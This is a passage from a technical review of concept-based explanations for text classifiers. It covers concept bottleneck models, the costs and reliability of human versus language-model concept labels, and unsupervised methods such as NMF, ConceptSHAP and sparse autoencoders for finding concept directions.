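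De Santis and colleagues have some evidence that LICEM depends on its concepts. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy by several percentage points, and changing a concept affected its predictions more than those of plain bottleneck models. These results rule out the possibility that LICEM ignores its concept scores, but its weights could also carry class information.

### Adding concepts until they suffice

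Every bottleneck model needs a list of concepts that is long enough for the task but still short enough to read. Bhan and colleagues address this with CT-CBM, which replaces the head of a fine-tuned classifier with a concept bottleneck.

1. Gemma-2-9B tags each training text with topics. A clustering algorithm groups similar tags, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", into candidate concepts.
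2. Each candidate gets a CAV, computed as a difference of means, and a score. The score is the concept's importance to the original classifier multiplied by how accurately the CAV detects it.
3. The first concept layer contains enough high-scoring concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts.
4. The method trains the bottleneck model in two versions. One uses only the concepts, and the other has an extra connection that goes straight from the embedding to the class.
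5. It adds more concepts and retrains until the concepts-only version performs at least 95% as well as the other. The extra connection is then deleted.

The extra connection also lets class information bypass the concept scores, which should reduce leakage. Bhan and colleagues test this only indirectly, since they evaluate accuracy, concept detection and the number of concepts.

With BERT, CT-CBM used 12 to 18 concepts, while C3M and CB-LLM used 41 to 78, and it detected its concepts more accurately than they did on all five datasets. Its classification accuracy was close to the original classifier's on four datasets, but on medical abstracts it fell from 62.7% to 56.7%. The stopping rule doesn't prevent such a drop because it compares the two bottleneck versions with each other, not with the original classifier.

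Those results used concept labels from the C3M procedure, in which the language model labels every text for every concept. CT-CBM's own labels take less computation because the language model processes each text only once, but the concepts are harder to detect. On AG News, the F1 score for concept detection fell from 74.5 to 52.1, while accuracy rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.1%.

Such errors can lead to an explanation that names the wrong concept. When Bhan and colleagues changed "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a business story, the predicted class switched to Sci/Tech. That switch is sensible, but the model attributed it to the concept "Security and identification methods".

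### Concepts without labels

Two other methods use no concept labels and learn the concepts along with the task. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, which has 20 concept vectors that start out random and compete for each token of the text. A concept's activation is the total attention it receives across all tokens, and a linear layer computes the class from these 20 totals. Additional losses make each concept respond to similar content in different texts and make the concepts differ from one another.

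Language models then test whether the concepts make sense. GPT-4o receives the 10 texts with the highest attention for a concept and describes what they have in common. GPT-4o-mini uses only this description to highlight matching words in other texts. Any difference between its highlights and the classifier's attention becomes an additional loss, and training continues. Concepts that GPT-4o classifies as meaningless are pushed towards zero.

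In ECO-Concept, the classifier changes along with its explanation, so making the explanation clearer need not make it less faithful. ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as a RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets, but between 15% and 40% of its concepts, depending on the dataset, still had no clear meaning.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reads concepts from several layers of the transformer instead of only the last. At each chosen layer, a small network turns every token's vector into concept activations, and a gate can suppress any of them for that token. The method combines the tokens' activations into one summary per layer. For each class, it weights the layers separately and computes the logit from the weighted summaries. The transformer works as before, but the predicted class depends only on the concept summaries. After training, language models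 name each concept from the phrases that activate it most.

To test whether the classifier uses these concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the activations of the 10 concepts that most supported a label to zero. On GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, the label's probability fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for 10 random concepts. The drop was larger, 0.37, in a control model without the losses that encourage distinct concepts. The test therefore shows that the classifier depends on the activations, but not that they correspond to ideas a person would recognise.

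### The cost in accuracy

The methods' good results on AG News are only partly reassuring, because the dataset has just four well-separated classes. The table adds a harder dataset for each method. Each cell gives the bottleneck model's result, then the unrestricted classifier's, in per cent. GoEmotions results are macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels), and the rest are accuracies.

| Method | AG News | Harder dataset |
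|---|---|---|
| C3M | 90.1 / 91.0 | Medical abstracts: 56.7 / 62.7 |
| CB-LLM | 90.0 / 91.0 | Medical abstracts: 57.9 / 62.7 |
| CT-CBM | 90.6 / 91.0 | Medical abstracts: 56.7 / 62.7 |
| LICEM, supervised | – | Drug reviews: 63.3 / 63.7 |
| Self-LICEM | – | Drug reviews: 66.5 / 63.7 |
| ECO-Concept | 94.1 / 94.1 | Restaurant reviews: 69.7 / 68.2 |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 94.4 / 94.8 | GoEmotions: 45.9 / 52.3 |
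| Same, on a frozen fine-tuned encoder | 95.1 / 94.8 | GoEmotions: 50.9 / 52.3 |

The rows come from different experiments with different underlying transformers, so only comparisons within a cell are fair. The bottleneck lowers the score by about a point or less on AG News, but by five or six points on medical abstracts and GoEmotions. On GoEmotions, the loss is mostly in rare emotions. LICEM and ECO-Concept show little or no loss, but they also constrain the model less, since LICEM can change its weights for each text and ECO-Concept can learn its own concepts.

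### A new model instead of an explanation of the old one

All of these methods produce a new classifier, and the explanation applies to that classifier. Suppose a company's existing BERT model rejected a customer's complaint last month, and engineers now convert it with CT-CBM. The concepts and weights of the converted model show how it would handle the complaint, but not why the old model rejected it. The two models could make different decisions even if their accuracy is similar. Classifiers with accuracies of 91.0% and 90.6% could disagree on as many as 18.4% of texts, if they never make a mistake on the same one.

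The frozen version of Gated Concept Adapters comes closest to the old model. It keeps the fine-tuned encoder unchanged and trains only a new concept-based part on top, so both models start from the same internal representation of the text. But the new part replaces the old head, and may use different information from that representation than the old head did.

In return, the engineers get concepts that the model has learned to represent. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict bird attributes from an ordinary classifier, 9.3% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. The engineers also get a model they can adjust. Ranjbar and colleagues took a toxicity classifier with concept adapters and learned how much to strengthen or weaken each concept, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Swapping one identity group for another in a comment then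 changed the toxicity logit by 0.24 on average instead of 0.45, while the F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

Readers of the explanations may gain less. Sun and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's outputs using its explanations. On AG News, people were right 86.7% of the time with ECO-Concept and 83.3% with COCKATIEL, the post-hoc method of Jourdan and colleagues, compared with 70.8% without any explanation. On beer reviews, they were right 98.3% of the time with ECO-Concept and 96.7% with COCKATIEL. A team that mainly wants people to be able to predict its classifier's outputs could therefore get most of the benefit from a post-hoc method, without replacing the classifier.

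## What concept labels cost and how good machine-made ones are

Concept activation vectors and supervised bottleneck models both depend on someone judging whether a text shows a concept. Each judgement may take only a few seconds, but most of the work is defining the concept, finding enough texts that show it and deciding what to do when annotators disagree.

### What goes into the price

It is hard to define a concept clearly enough for annotators to agree on it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected German comments on political parties' TikTok videos and labelled them for hostility towards immigrants. In a pilot, ten annotators read written guidelines and answered a single yes-or-no question. Their agreement was only 0.175, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they disagreed about when criticism of a policy becomes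 an attack on a group. The researchers then asked new annotators two separate questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure, which is still only moderate.

Specialist concepts need far more preparation. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) uses biomedical abstracts, and the labelling guideline for one of its text collections is 47 pages long. The paper reports that a domain expert took nearly six months to label 300 abstracts, or two or three per working day if the expert did nothing else. The expert was choosing from 29,367 concepts, which is much slower than answering yes or no about one.

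If a concept is rare, annotators spend most of their time on texts that don't show it. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to pick out the 25,974 comments about immigration from a set of 277,902, at a computing cost of $6.14. Another option is to pay people to write the examples. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers $0.25 per edit to change what a restaurant review said about one aspect, such as noise. The edited review differs from the original mainly in that aspect, so the two make a cleaner comparison for a CAV than a concept text and a random one. However, people asked to add a complaint about noise may not write it the way real customers do.

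Most studies use several annotators per text, because individuals apply different thresholds. In the main round of the TikTok study, one annotator marked 16% of comments as hostile and another 37%. Abraham and colleagues had five workers judge each text. At least three of the five agreed on all but 1.4% of the judgements about individual aspects, and on all but 12% of the overall ratings, which ranged from one to five stars.

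A majority vote settles most disagreements between annotators, but the resulting labels are less reliable than unanimous ones. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the majority label on 96.3% of the comments where the annotators had been unanimous and 71.8% of those where they had been split.

Researchers also pay for labels they can't use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Many of the workers were too unreliable to keep but still had to be paid, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for local students.

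### Measured prices

Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, or about $0.083 per comment. Labels from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, cost about $0.001 per comment. For the 3,800 training comments, they put the cost at $316 for human labels and $4.10 for the model's.

This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of human labels. Some of the 5,000 comments had three or six annotators, so the $416 paid for 8,150 judgements at about $0.051 each. The training comments had only one annotator each, so labelling them cost about $194 at that rate. This makes human labels 47 times as expensive as the model's, rather than 77 times.

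The saving also excludes the cost of the human labels needed to check the machine labels. The study's test set of 1,200 comments took a little over half of all the judgements, which cost roughly $220. Labelling the pool of 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28. A smaller test set might be enough, but a team that checks its machine labels properly could easily spend more on checking them than on producing them.

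*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives prices for another kind of concept label, the sentiment a text expresses about a particular aspect. The table lists these prices alongside those for the other labels.

| Study | What the price covers | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | One comment, two questions | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Abraham and colleagues | One worker's check of one review | $0.035 | – |
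| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | One text (three workers, or one pass by a model) | £0.41 | $0.0025 self-hosted, $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | One usable example | $0.93 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | One abstract | About 0.4 working days | Under $0.002 |

Prices vary between tasks because the texts differ in length and the questions in difficulty, but they vary even more between models. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the estimated price of one prediction ranges from $0.00002 to $0.28, a factor of 14,000, and at the top of that range a language model is no cheaper than a crowdworker.

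### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants labels for four concepts, such as rude service and good food, on 10,000 restaurant reviews. That is 40,000 labels. At the TikTok study's prices, the options are:

| Design | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four concepts, one annotator | 40,000 | $3,320 |
| Four concepts, five annotators | 200,000 | $16,600 |
| Four concepts, language model | 40,000 | $40 |
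| One CAV, screened by one annotator | 1,000 | $83 |

The last row assumes that the CAV needs 50 positive examples and that 5% of reviews show the concept, so someone has to read about 1,000 reviews to find them. Labelling the same concept on all 10,000 reviews for a bottleneck model would cost $830.

The human figures are probably too high. At $0.051 per judgement, the first two rows fall to about $2,040 and $10,200. One annotator who answers all four questions after a single reading should also cost less than four annotators who each read the review. But none of the figures includes the cost of writing the guidelines or running a pilot.

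A team building a CAV can save most of the money by having a language model find candidates and paying people to confirm them. In the TikTok study, human annotators confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. At that rate, 50 confirmed examples require about 82 candidates, which would cost about $7 to check, plus a dollar or two for the model's search. A rarer concept would probably produce more false alarms. The CAV would also be built only from examples the model flagged, which may exclude subtle ones.

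Writing the examples is cheap too. At the CEBaB rates, 50 edited reviews would cost $12.50, and five checks of each would add $8.75.

Labelling can also be split between people and models, or between two models. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a model labelled the transcripts and people corrected its work, which took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a cascade where a cheap model labels every text and a more expensive one relabels those where the first model's confidence is low. On the median task, the cascade scored 0.674, compared with 0.678 for the more expensive model alone, at 56% of the cost.

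### How good the machine's labels are

In the TikTok study, machine labels were good enough to train a classifier. Hakimi and colleagues fine-tuned four transformers on the same 3,800 comments, once with human labels and once with GPT-5.2's. On a human-labelled test set, the two versions' macro-F1 scores differed by at most 0.004 for three transformers, and the version trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored 0.034 higher for the fourth. Compared with training on the 3,800 human-labelled comments, training on 24,774 machine-labelled ones raised the score by 0.024 to 0.045 for three transformers and lowered it by 0.022 for the other. Hostility was a class rather than a concept in this study, but the two are judged in much the same way.

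These results depended on the model and the question. With the same number of comments, labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did slightly worse than human labels on all four transformers. GPT-5.2 also did worse with the single question that had confused the human annotators. It marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, compared with 34% when it answered the two questions separately.

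Machine-made labels agree closely with human labels for some concepts. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model labelled ambition and envy correctly 92% of the time. But the test included only examples that the human annotators had labelled confidently, so it left out borderline cases, where a model is most likely to go wrong.

The biomedical labels were much worse. Liu and colleagues compared their machine labels with manual ones and found an F1 score of 55.4 out of 100 for one vocabulary and 27.6 for the other. For the second vocabulary, a model trained on 200 manually labelled passages reached an F1 score of at least 38.5, while no model trained on machine labels got above 18.5, even with 16,415 abstracts. Some of the disagreement came from omissions in the manual labels. In a sample of 104 machine labels counted as false, 17.3% named concepts that were in the text but that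 the human annotators had missed.

### What bad labels do to a concept model

The most direct measurements of how label errors affect a bottleneck model come from image classification. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on bird photographs after randomly flipping some of the concept labels. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy from 74.3% to 57.7%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 4.0%.

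Those models learned the concepts and the species separately. When Park and colleagues trained both together with 40% of labels flipped, the model still named the species correctly 50.1% of the time, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%, not far above chance. This looks like the leakage that joint training allows.

The same study tested labels from ChatGPT, which described each species instead of looking at each photograph. Its labels matched the expert ones only 21.8% of the time, yet accuracy fell only to 68.5%, a much smaller loss than from flipping 10% of labels at random. A likely reason is that every photograph of a species got the same set of attributes, which can identify the species even if the attributes are wrong. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concept labels are right. Park and colleagues did not test text models, so it is unclear whether those lose as much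 accuracy.

### Random and patterned errors

Whether labelling errors are random or systematic matters for a CAV. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random errors as varying unpredictably from text to text, and systematic errors as pushing the labels in a consistent direction.

In the toy classifier, the concept texts averaged (2.6, 1.8) and the random texts (2, 1), so the difference of means was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose 30% of the "concept" texts are mislabelled. If the errors are random, the mislabelled texts also average (2, 1), and the CAV becomes

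0.7·(2.6, 1.8) + 0.3·(2, 1) − (2, 1) = (0.42, 0.56)

This vector is shorter but points in the same direction, so the TCAV score is still 1. The estimate would vary more with few examples, but more examples would fix that.

Now suppose the errors share a pattern. The labeller mistakes a certain kind of angry review for the concept, and those reviews average (1, 1). The CAV becomes

0.7·(2.6, 1.8) + 0.3·(1, 1) − (2, 1) = (0.12, 0.56)

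The sensitivity falls from 0.4 to 2·0.12 − 0.56 = −0.32, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. A reader would conclude from the explanation that the concept counts against the class, when it actually counts in favour. Collecting more labels from the same source would only make this wrong result more stable.

Language models do make errors of this kind. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 were each run in two configurations, and all four marked comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than the human annotators did. Too few comments were about border control for this to have much effect on overall accuracy, but a CAV for "border control" or "hostility" could still confuse the two. The expert who relabelled 120 comments disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of them, and in 26 of those cases the model had labelled a comment hostile that the expert had not. Liu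 and colleagues found that a similar tendency to read too much into a text accounted for more than half of the 104 labels they examined.

Taking a majority vote among several models may not reduce bias in the labels. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared many combinations of models and prompts on YouTube replies. The models agreed more with one another than with the manual labels, except on the easiest fifth of the replies. Choosing the most accurate combination did not reliably reduce the bias either.

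Labelling errors can also depend on the class. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates an annotator that misses 3% of positive cases in one group and 30% in another. If a language model missed rude service at those rates in negative and positive reviews, and 40% of both kinds mentioned it, the labels would show it in 38.8% of negative reviews but only 28% of positive ones. A model trained on these labels could learn a link between rude service and negative reviews that does not exist in the texts. To catch this, a team has to compare human and machine labels within each class and topic, which takes a larger human-labelled sample than measuring overall accuracy.

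### Concepts nobody thought to label

Even perfect labels cover only the concepts chosen for labelling. Abraham and colleagues chose four: food, service, ambiance and noise. One of their reviews reads, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." It mentions none of these concepts, yet four out of five workers gave it three stars. If a classifier had learned that hotel restaurants get middling ratings, adding more labels for the four concepts would not reveal it.

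Leaving a concept off the list affects the two kinds of labelled method differently. A bottleneck model without leakage cannot use the missing cue, so its accuracy is likely to fall. With TCAV, the existing classifier continues to use the cue, but the scores do not show this. If the cue often occurs together with a listed concept, the scores may even attribute its influence to that concept.

Cheap labels make longer concept lists affordable. At $0.001 per label, a team could label 10,000 texts for 200 concepts for $2,000, less than it would pay to have one annotator label each text for four concepts. A language model can also write the list, as ChatGPT does for CB-LLM. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) ask a model which concepts a human annotator would check, have it label sample texts, and drop any concept whose labels look close to random.

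A list made this way may include ideas that the team overlooked, but it still describes how a sensible reader would do the task. A classifier may have learned cues that such a reader would never check, such as a website's formatting or a phrase that happened to be common in one class of its training data. The classifier's own embeddings are a better place to look for these cues, although people must then interpret the directions found there.

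## Finding directions without concept labels

To find concept directions without labels, researchers collect the embeddings of many texts and use an algorithm to search for directions that recur in them. The algorithm's designer has to decide what makes one set of directions better than another.

### Splitting the table of embeddings

Suppose the embeddings of n texts form a table A, with one row per text and one column per coordinate. Most methods look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

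A ≈ U·Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how active those directions are in one text. (The raised T swaps W's rows and columns so that the sizes match.) With 10,000 texts, 768 coordinates and 20 concepts, A contains 7.68 million numbers, while U and W together contain about 215,000. U and W are too small to reproduce A exactly, so fitting them to A captures patterns that many texts share.

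Many pairs of tables fit A about equally well, and each method narrows the choice by adding constraints. K-means clustering, for example, allows each text only one concept, so a review that praises the food and complains about the waiter can be assigned to food or service, but not both. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several popular methods look for such a pair of tables and differ only in their constraints. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes the same point.

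COCKATIEL uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows any number of concepts per text but no negative numbers:

minimise ½·‖A − U·Wᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between A and its reconstruction. Three reviews in the toy classifier's two-number embedding space show what a solution looks like. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), NMF could split them like this:

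- (2, 0) = 2·a + 0·b
- (2.6, 0.8) = 2·a + 1·b
- (1.2, 1.6) = 0·a + 2·b

The coefficients on the right are the rows of U. To explain a new review, we keep W fixed and solve only for the new row of U, which takes far less computation than repeating the factorisation.

Because NMF uses no negative numbers, concepts cannot cancel each other in an embedding. Fel and colleagues argue that this leads NMF to find parts, such as an animal's head, instead of contrasts between whole images. NMF also tends to set many activations to zero, which keeps each explanation short. On three image classifiers, between 44% and 68% of the activations were zero, and the reconstruction error was only slightly higher than the lowest possible for the same number of directions.

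Jourdan and colleagues applied NMF to a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews and named the most important directions by hand. The directions for the positive class were "the favorite movie", technically good or interesting films, and good comedies or family films. Those for the negative class were the worst films, middling films, and boring or stupid ones. These distinctions are finer than positive and negative, though most still describe a degree or kind of approval.

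They also tested whether NMF finds concepts that people had marked independently. They trained a classifier to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, then searched for directions that matched passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 annotated reviews. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance had an F1 score of 69.4 out of 100, but the best match for palate reached only 32.4. The researchers used the annotations to pick the best direction for each aspect, whereas a user without annotations would have to find the "appearance" direction among the 20 by reading.

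### Which texts, and how many concepts

COCKATIEL runs NMF separately for each class, using only texts that the classifier assigns to that class, so the positive and negative classes get separate lists of concepts. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues instead factorise the embeddings of all classes together, so one direction can count for one class and against another. A shared list helps explain how the classifier tells two classes apart, while separate lists may give more detail within each class.

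The texts can also be cut into smaller pieces before they go through the classifier. Jourdan and colleagues considered three options:

- **Whole texts** capture the overall mood of a review, but one embedding may mix several ideas.
- **Sentences** usually contain fewer ideas. The researchers required at least six words, because very short sentences in the beer reviews were too simple to convey much.
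- **Clauses** are shorter still and can separate "the food was good" from "but the waiter was rude".

They ruled out single words and pairs of words as too unfocused to explain anything. Shorter excerpts have a drawback, however, because a classifier trained on full reviews has rarely processed a lone clause, and its embedding of the clause may differ from what the clause contributes within a review.

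The user also has to choose the number of concepts. Jourdan and colleagues tried 10 and 20 on the beer reviews, and changing the number took only a few minutes of computing. Going from 10 to 20 raised the F1 score for appearance from 59.7 to 69.4 but lowered the score for taste from 50.9 to 48.4. Zhao and colleagues applied their own method to BERT's last layer with between 3 and 100 concepts. More concepts preserved more of the classifier's predictions and usually made each concept more coherent. But removing a single concept changed the predictions most when there were about as many concepts as classes, probably because each concept then contained much of the evidence for one class.

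Once the directions are fixed, researchers still have to decide how much activation counts as a concept being "present". Jourdan and colleagues use the top 10% of each direction's values. This rule is easy to apply, but it makes every concept equally common, so a broad concept like acting appears as often as a narrow one like an obscure film festival.

### The cost of non-negative embeddings

NMF works only if the embeddings contain no negative numbers, but most transformer classifiers produce some. Jourdan and colleagues solve this by adding a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, after the first layer of RoBERTa's classification head. They collect the embeddings from the ReLU's output, so g contains only the last layer of the head.

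Adding a ReLU changes the classifier. If the toy classifier's embedding is (2.6, −0.8), the score is 2·2.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 5. A ReLU turns the embedding into (2.6, 0), and the score drops to 4.2. Fine-tuning, which Jourdan and colleagues used, can make the model work well with the ReLU, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original, as with concept bottlenecks. COCKATIEL is therefore post-hoc only for classifiers that already have a non-negative layer.

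Poché and colleagues faced the same problem in *ConSim*. They fine-tuned extra versions of DistilBERT and T5 with positive embeddings and treated these as separate models. Llama-3-8B, which they did not fine-tune, had no version with positive embeddings.

Semi-NMF avoids this requirement. It keeps the activations non-negative but lets the directions have negative coordinates, so it can handle the embeddings of an unmodified classifier. A concept still cannot be present in a negative amount, but one direction can now cancel part of another, so the concepts may resemble separate parts less closely. The INTERPRETO library includes semi-NMF and convex NMF, which makes each direction a non-negative combination of actual embeddings.

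### PCA, SVD and ICA

Principal component analysis (PCA) allows both positive and negative values. It subtracts the average embedding and finds the direction along which the texts differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. For the three toy reviews, the first direction is about (−0.62, 0.78), or roughly "more b and less a". The review containing only a has an activation of −0.67, and a reader would have to work out what a negative amount of the concept means.

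Singular value decomposition (SVD) is nearly the same as PCA, but it doesn't subtract the average. For a given number of directions, SVD rebuilds the table with the smallest possible error, and PCA does the same for the table with the average subtracted. Both work on any classifier without modification. But a direction that accounts for much of the variation may not correspond to one idea or affect the predicted class.

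PCA can also miss a concept that every text shares. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which appears in nearly every picture of a dog and so explains little of the variation among them. In text, PCA applied only to the Sports class might miss whatever the sports articles have in common. This is less of a problem when the table covers all classes, because the shared feature then separates sports from other news. PCA's directions must also be at right angles to each other, which makes it hard to represent related ideas such as "rude service" and "slow service".

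Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose activations are statistically independent, so that knowing one activation gives no information about the others. It doesn't need non-negative embeddings, but it also doesn't push activations to zero. When Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 ICA directions from each of several classifiers, every direction was active in every text, so a complete explanation of one text would have to mention all 20.

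In *ConSim*, a language model tried to predict a classifier's outputs from explanations of the classifier, and NMF performed best overall. SVD scored higher than NMF on several conventional measures but gave less useful concepts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders and ICA also did well, while PCA and SVD did worse than the baselines. It also warns that a language model can bypass the explanations in such a test, so the ranking may not hold for human readers.

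### Directions that preserve the prediction

All of these factorisations approximate the whole embedding, including the parts that the classifier ignores. If the toy embeddings varied mostly along (1, 2), PCA would return that direction first, even though moving along it never changes the score. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by including the classifier in the search for directions. Its method is now known as ConceptSHAP, after the Shapley-value score it uses to rank concepts.

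ConceptSHAP looks for a set of directions that is enough to recover the class. It first takes the dot product of the embedding with each direction and sets small values to zero. A small neural network, q, then turns the results into a rebuilt embedding, and the classifier's own g computes a class from it. The quality of the set is its completeness:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance accuracy)

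A completeness of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier with an accuracy of 0.9. Chance is 0.5 with two equally common classes, so the accuracy from the concepts was about 0.5 + 0.97·0.4 = 0.89. That classifier was a convolutional network, but later studies applied the method to transformers.

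Training adjusts the directions and q while the classifier stays fixed. It maximises the probability of the correct class after the embedding has passed through the concepts, plus two terms meant to make the directions readable. One term rewards each direction for being close to its nearest text fragments, and the other penalises directions for being similar to each other.

Completeness alone would not produce useful concepts. The toy classifier's score is the dot product of the embedding with (2, −1), minus 1, so the single direction (2, −1) is enough to recover every prediction. But this direction only restates the class score, and a reader would learn nothing from it about acting, plot or service. The additional terms discourage this outcome but don't rule it out. Zhao and colleagues, who built on ConceptSHAP, found that most concepts from the later layers of BERT matched a single class.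 Concepts from earlier layers were more abstract and applied across classes, and some were purely grammatical, such as a concept for nouns.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method, ConceptSHAP, on artificial images that each contained up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. They extracted five concepts each with ConceptSHAP, PCA and k-means, then showed people the image patches closest to each concept. People identified all five relevant shapes with ConceptSHAP, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA and 3.75 with k-means. This supports using the classifier to guide the search, at least when the right concepts are distinct shapes.

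One weakness of the completeness formula is that it counts how often the concepts lead to the true class. The network q could learn to correct some of the classifier's mistakes, which would raise the score even though the explanation would not match the classifier's predictions in those cases. Counting how often the concepts lead to the classifier's own prediction is safer.

### Directions whose removal changes the prediction

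HI-Concept, the method of Zhao and colleagues, makes that comparison. It also addresses the problem that a set of directions can recover nearly every prediction while no single direction makes much difference. The training minimises the sum of four losses:

- **Prediction loss:** the rebuilt embedding should lead to the same class probabilities as the original.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the rebuilt embedding should be close to the original.
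- **Readability loss:** this combines the two terms from ConceptSHAP.
- **Removal loss:** removing a concept should change the output.

For a text x and concept i, the removal loss is

−|p(x without concept i) − p(x with all concepts)|

where p stands for the class probabilities computed from the rebuilt embedding. The minus sign means that a larger change gives a lower loss. Removing a concept means setting its activation to zero before q rebuilds the embedding. The user can keep the other weights at their recommended values and tune only the weight of the removal loss, which Zhao and colleagues set between 1 and 3.

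For BERT on AG News, adding the removal loss doubled the average effect of removing one concept, from 0.029 to 0.058. The share of predictions left unchanged by the reconstruction fell only from 99.92% to 99.90%. The concepts also looked more specific. One ConceptSHAP concept had keywords such as "first", "new", "red" and "Yankees", while a HI-Concept one had "NBA", "football", "team" and "coach". Dropping the prediction loss instead reduced the share of unchanged predictions to 68%, so a large removal effect is not enough by itself.

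However, the removal loss trains q as well as the directions. Suppose one of the directions is (1, 2), which has no effect on the toy classifier's score. When its activation is set to zero, q could still produce an embedding with a very low h1, and the score would fall sharply. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when all the concepts are present. A large effect could therefore come partly from how q's output changes when a concept is removed, rather than from the classifier's use of that concept. NMF avoids this problem because it rebuilds embeddings by adding up fixed directions.

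### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has more directions than the embedding has coordinates, but uses only a few of them for each text. This design rests on the hypothesis that a network can store more concepts than it has coordinates, as long as few of them occur together. The SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an embedding e into activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from them:

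z = TopK(W_enc·e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec·z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the concept directions. The TopK rule keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a toy SAE has four directions, the first two being a and b, and the encoder gives (2, 1, 0.3, 0.1) for one review. With K = 2, the rule leaves (2, 1, 0, 0), and if b_dec is zero, the decoder returns 2·a + 1·b = (2.6, 0.8). For a different review, the two largest activations might be those of the other two directions.

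The main training loss is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance between the embedding and the average of its batch. A value of 0.1 means the SAE fails to account for a tenth of the variation. Some directions may stop activating on any text during training, so researchers often add a second loss that helps make them active again.

An SAE has two advantages over NMF. It accepts negative coordinates, so the classifier needs no ReLU, and it computes the activations of a new text in a single step. But its output is much longer. Le Bail and colleagues gave their SAEs twice as many directions as the embedding has coordinates, or 1,536 for the smaller BERT. Most of these directions help rebuild the embedding and may have nothing to do with the class.

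Developers of SAEs for general language models train them on huge collections of text. Le Bail and colleagues instead used only the 12,000 to 120,000 training texts of each classification task. They took one embedding per text and trained on 10 million embeddings, counting repeats, so they used each AG News article about 83 times and each tweet in the smallest dataset more than 800 times. They suspect that this repetition made some directions active in a large share of the texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average direction was active in 42% of the texts, which is too many for a specific concept.

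### ClassifSAE

To address both problems, Le Bail and colleagues developed ClassifSAE. It reserves a small group of the SAE's directions, 20 in their main experiments, for concepts that matter to the class. The remaining directions help with reconstruction during training, and the researchers discard them afterwards. The training combines three losses:

L = 0.01·L_reconstruction + 1·L_class + 0.01·L_frequency

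The reconstruction loss is the same as in an ordinary SAE. For the class loss, a small linear classifier uses only the 20 reserved activations to predict the class that the original classifier predicted. This pushes information about the class into those activations.

The frequency loss penalizes any direction that is active in more than 10% of the texts. In a batch of 500 texts, it excludes the 50 strongest activations of each direction and adds up the rest as a penalty. Le Bail and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict limit because a random batch may contain more texts about a concept than usual. With all three losses, the average direction was active in 10% of the texts for Llama and 9.5% for BERT, compared with 20% for the plain SAE.

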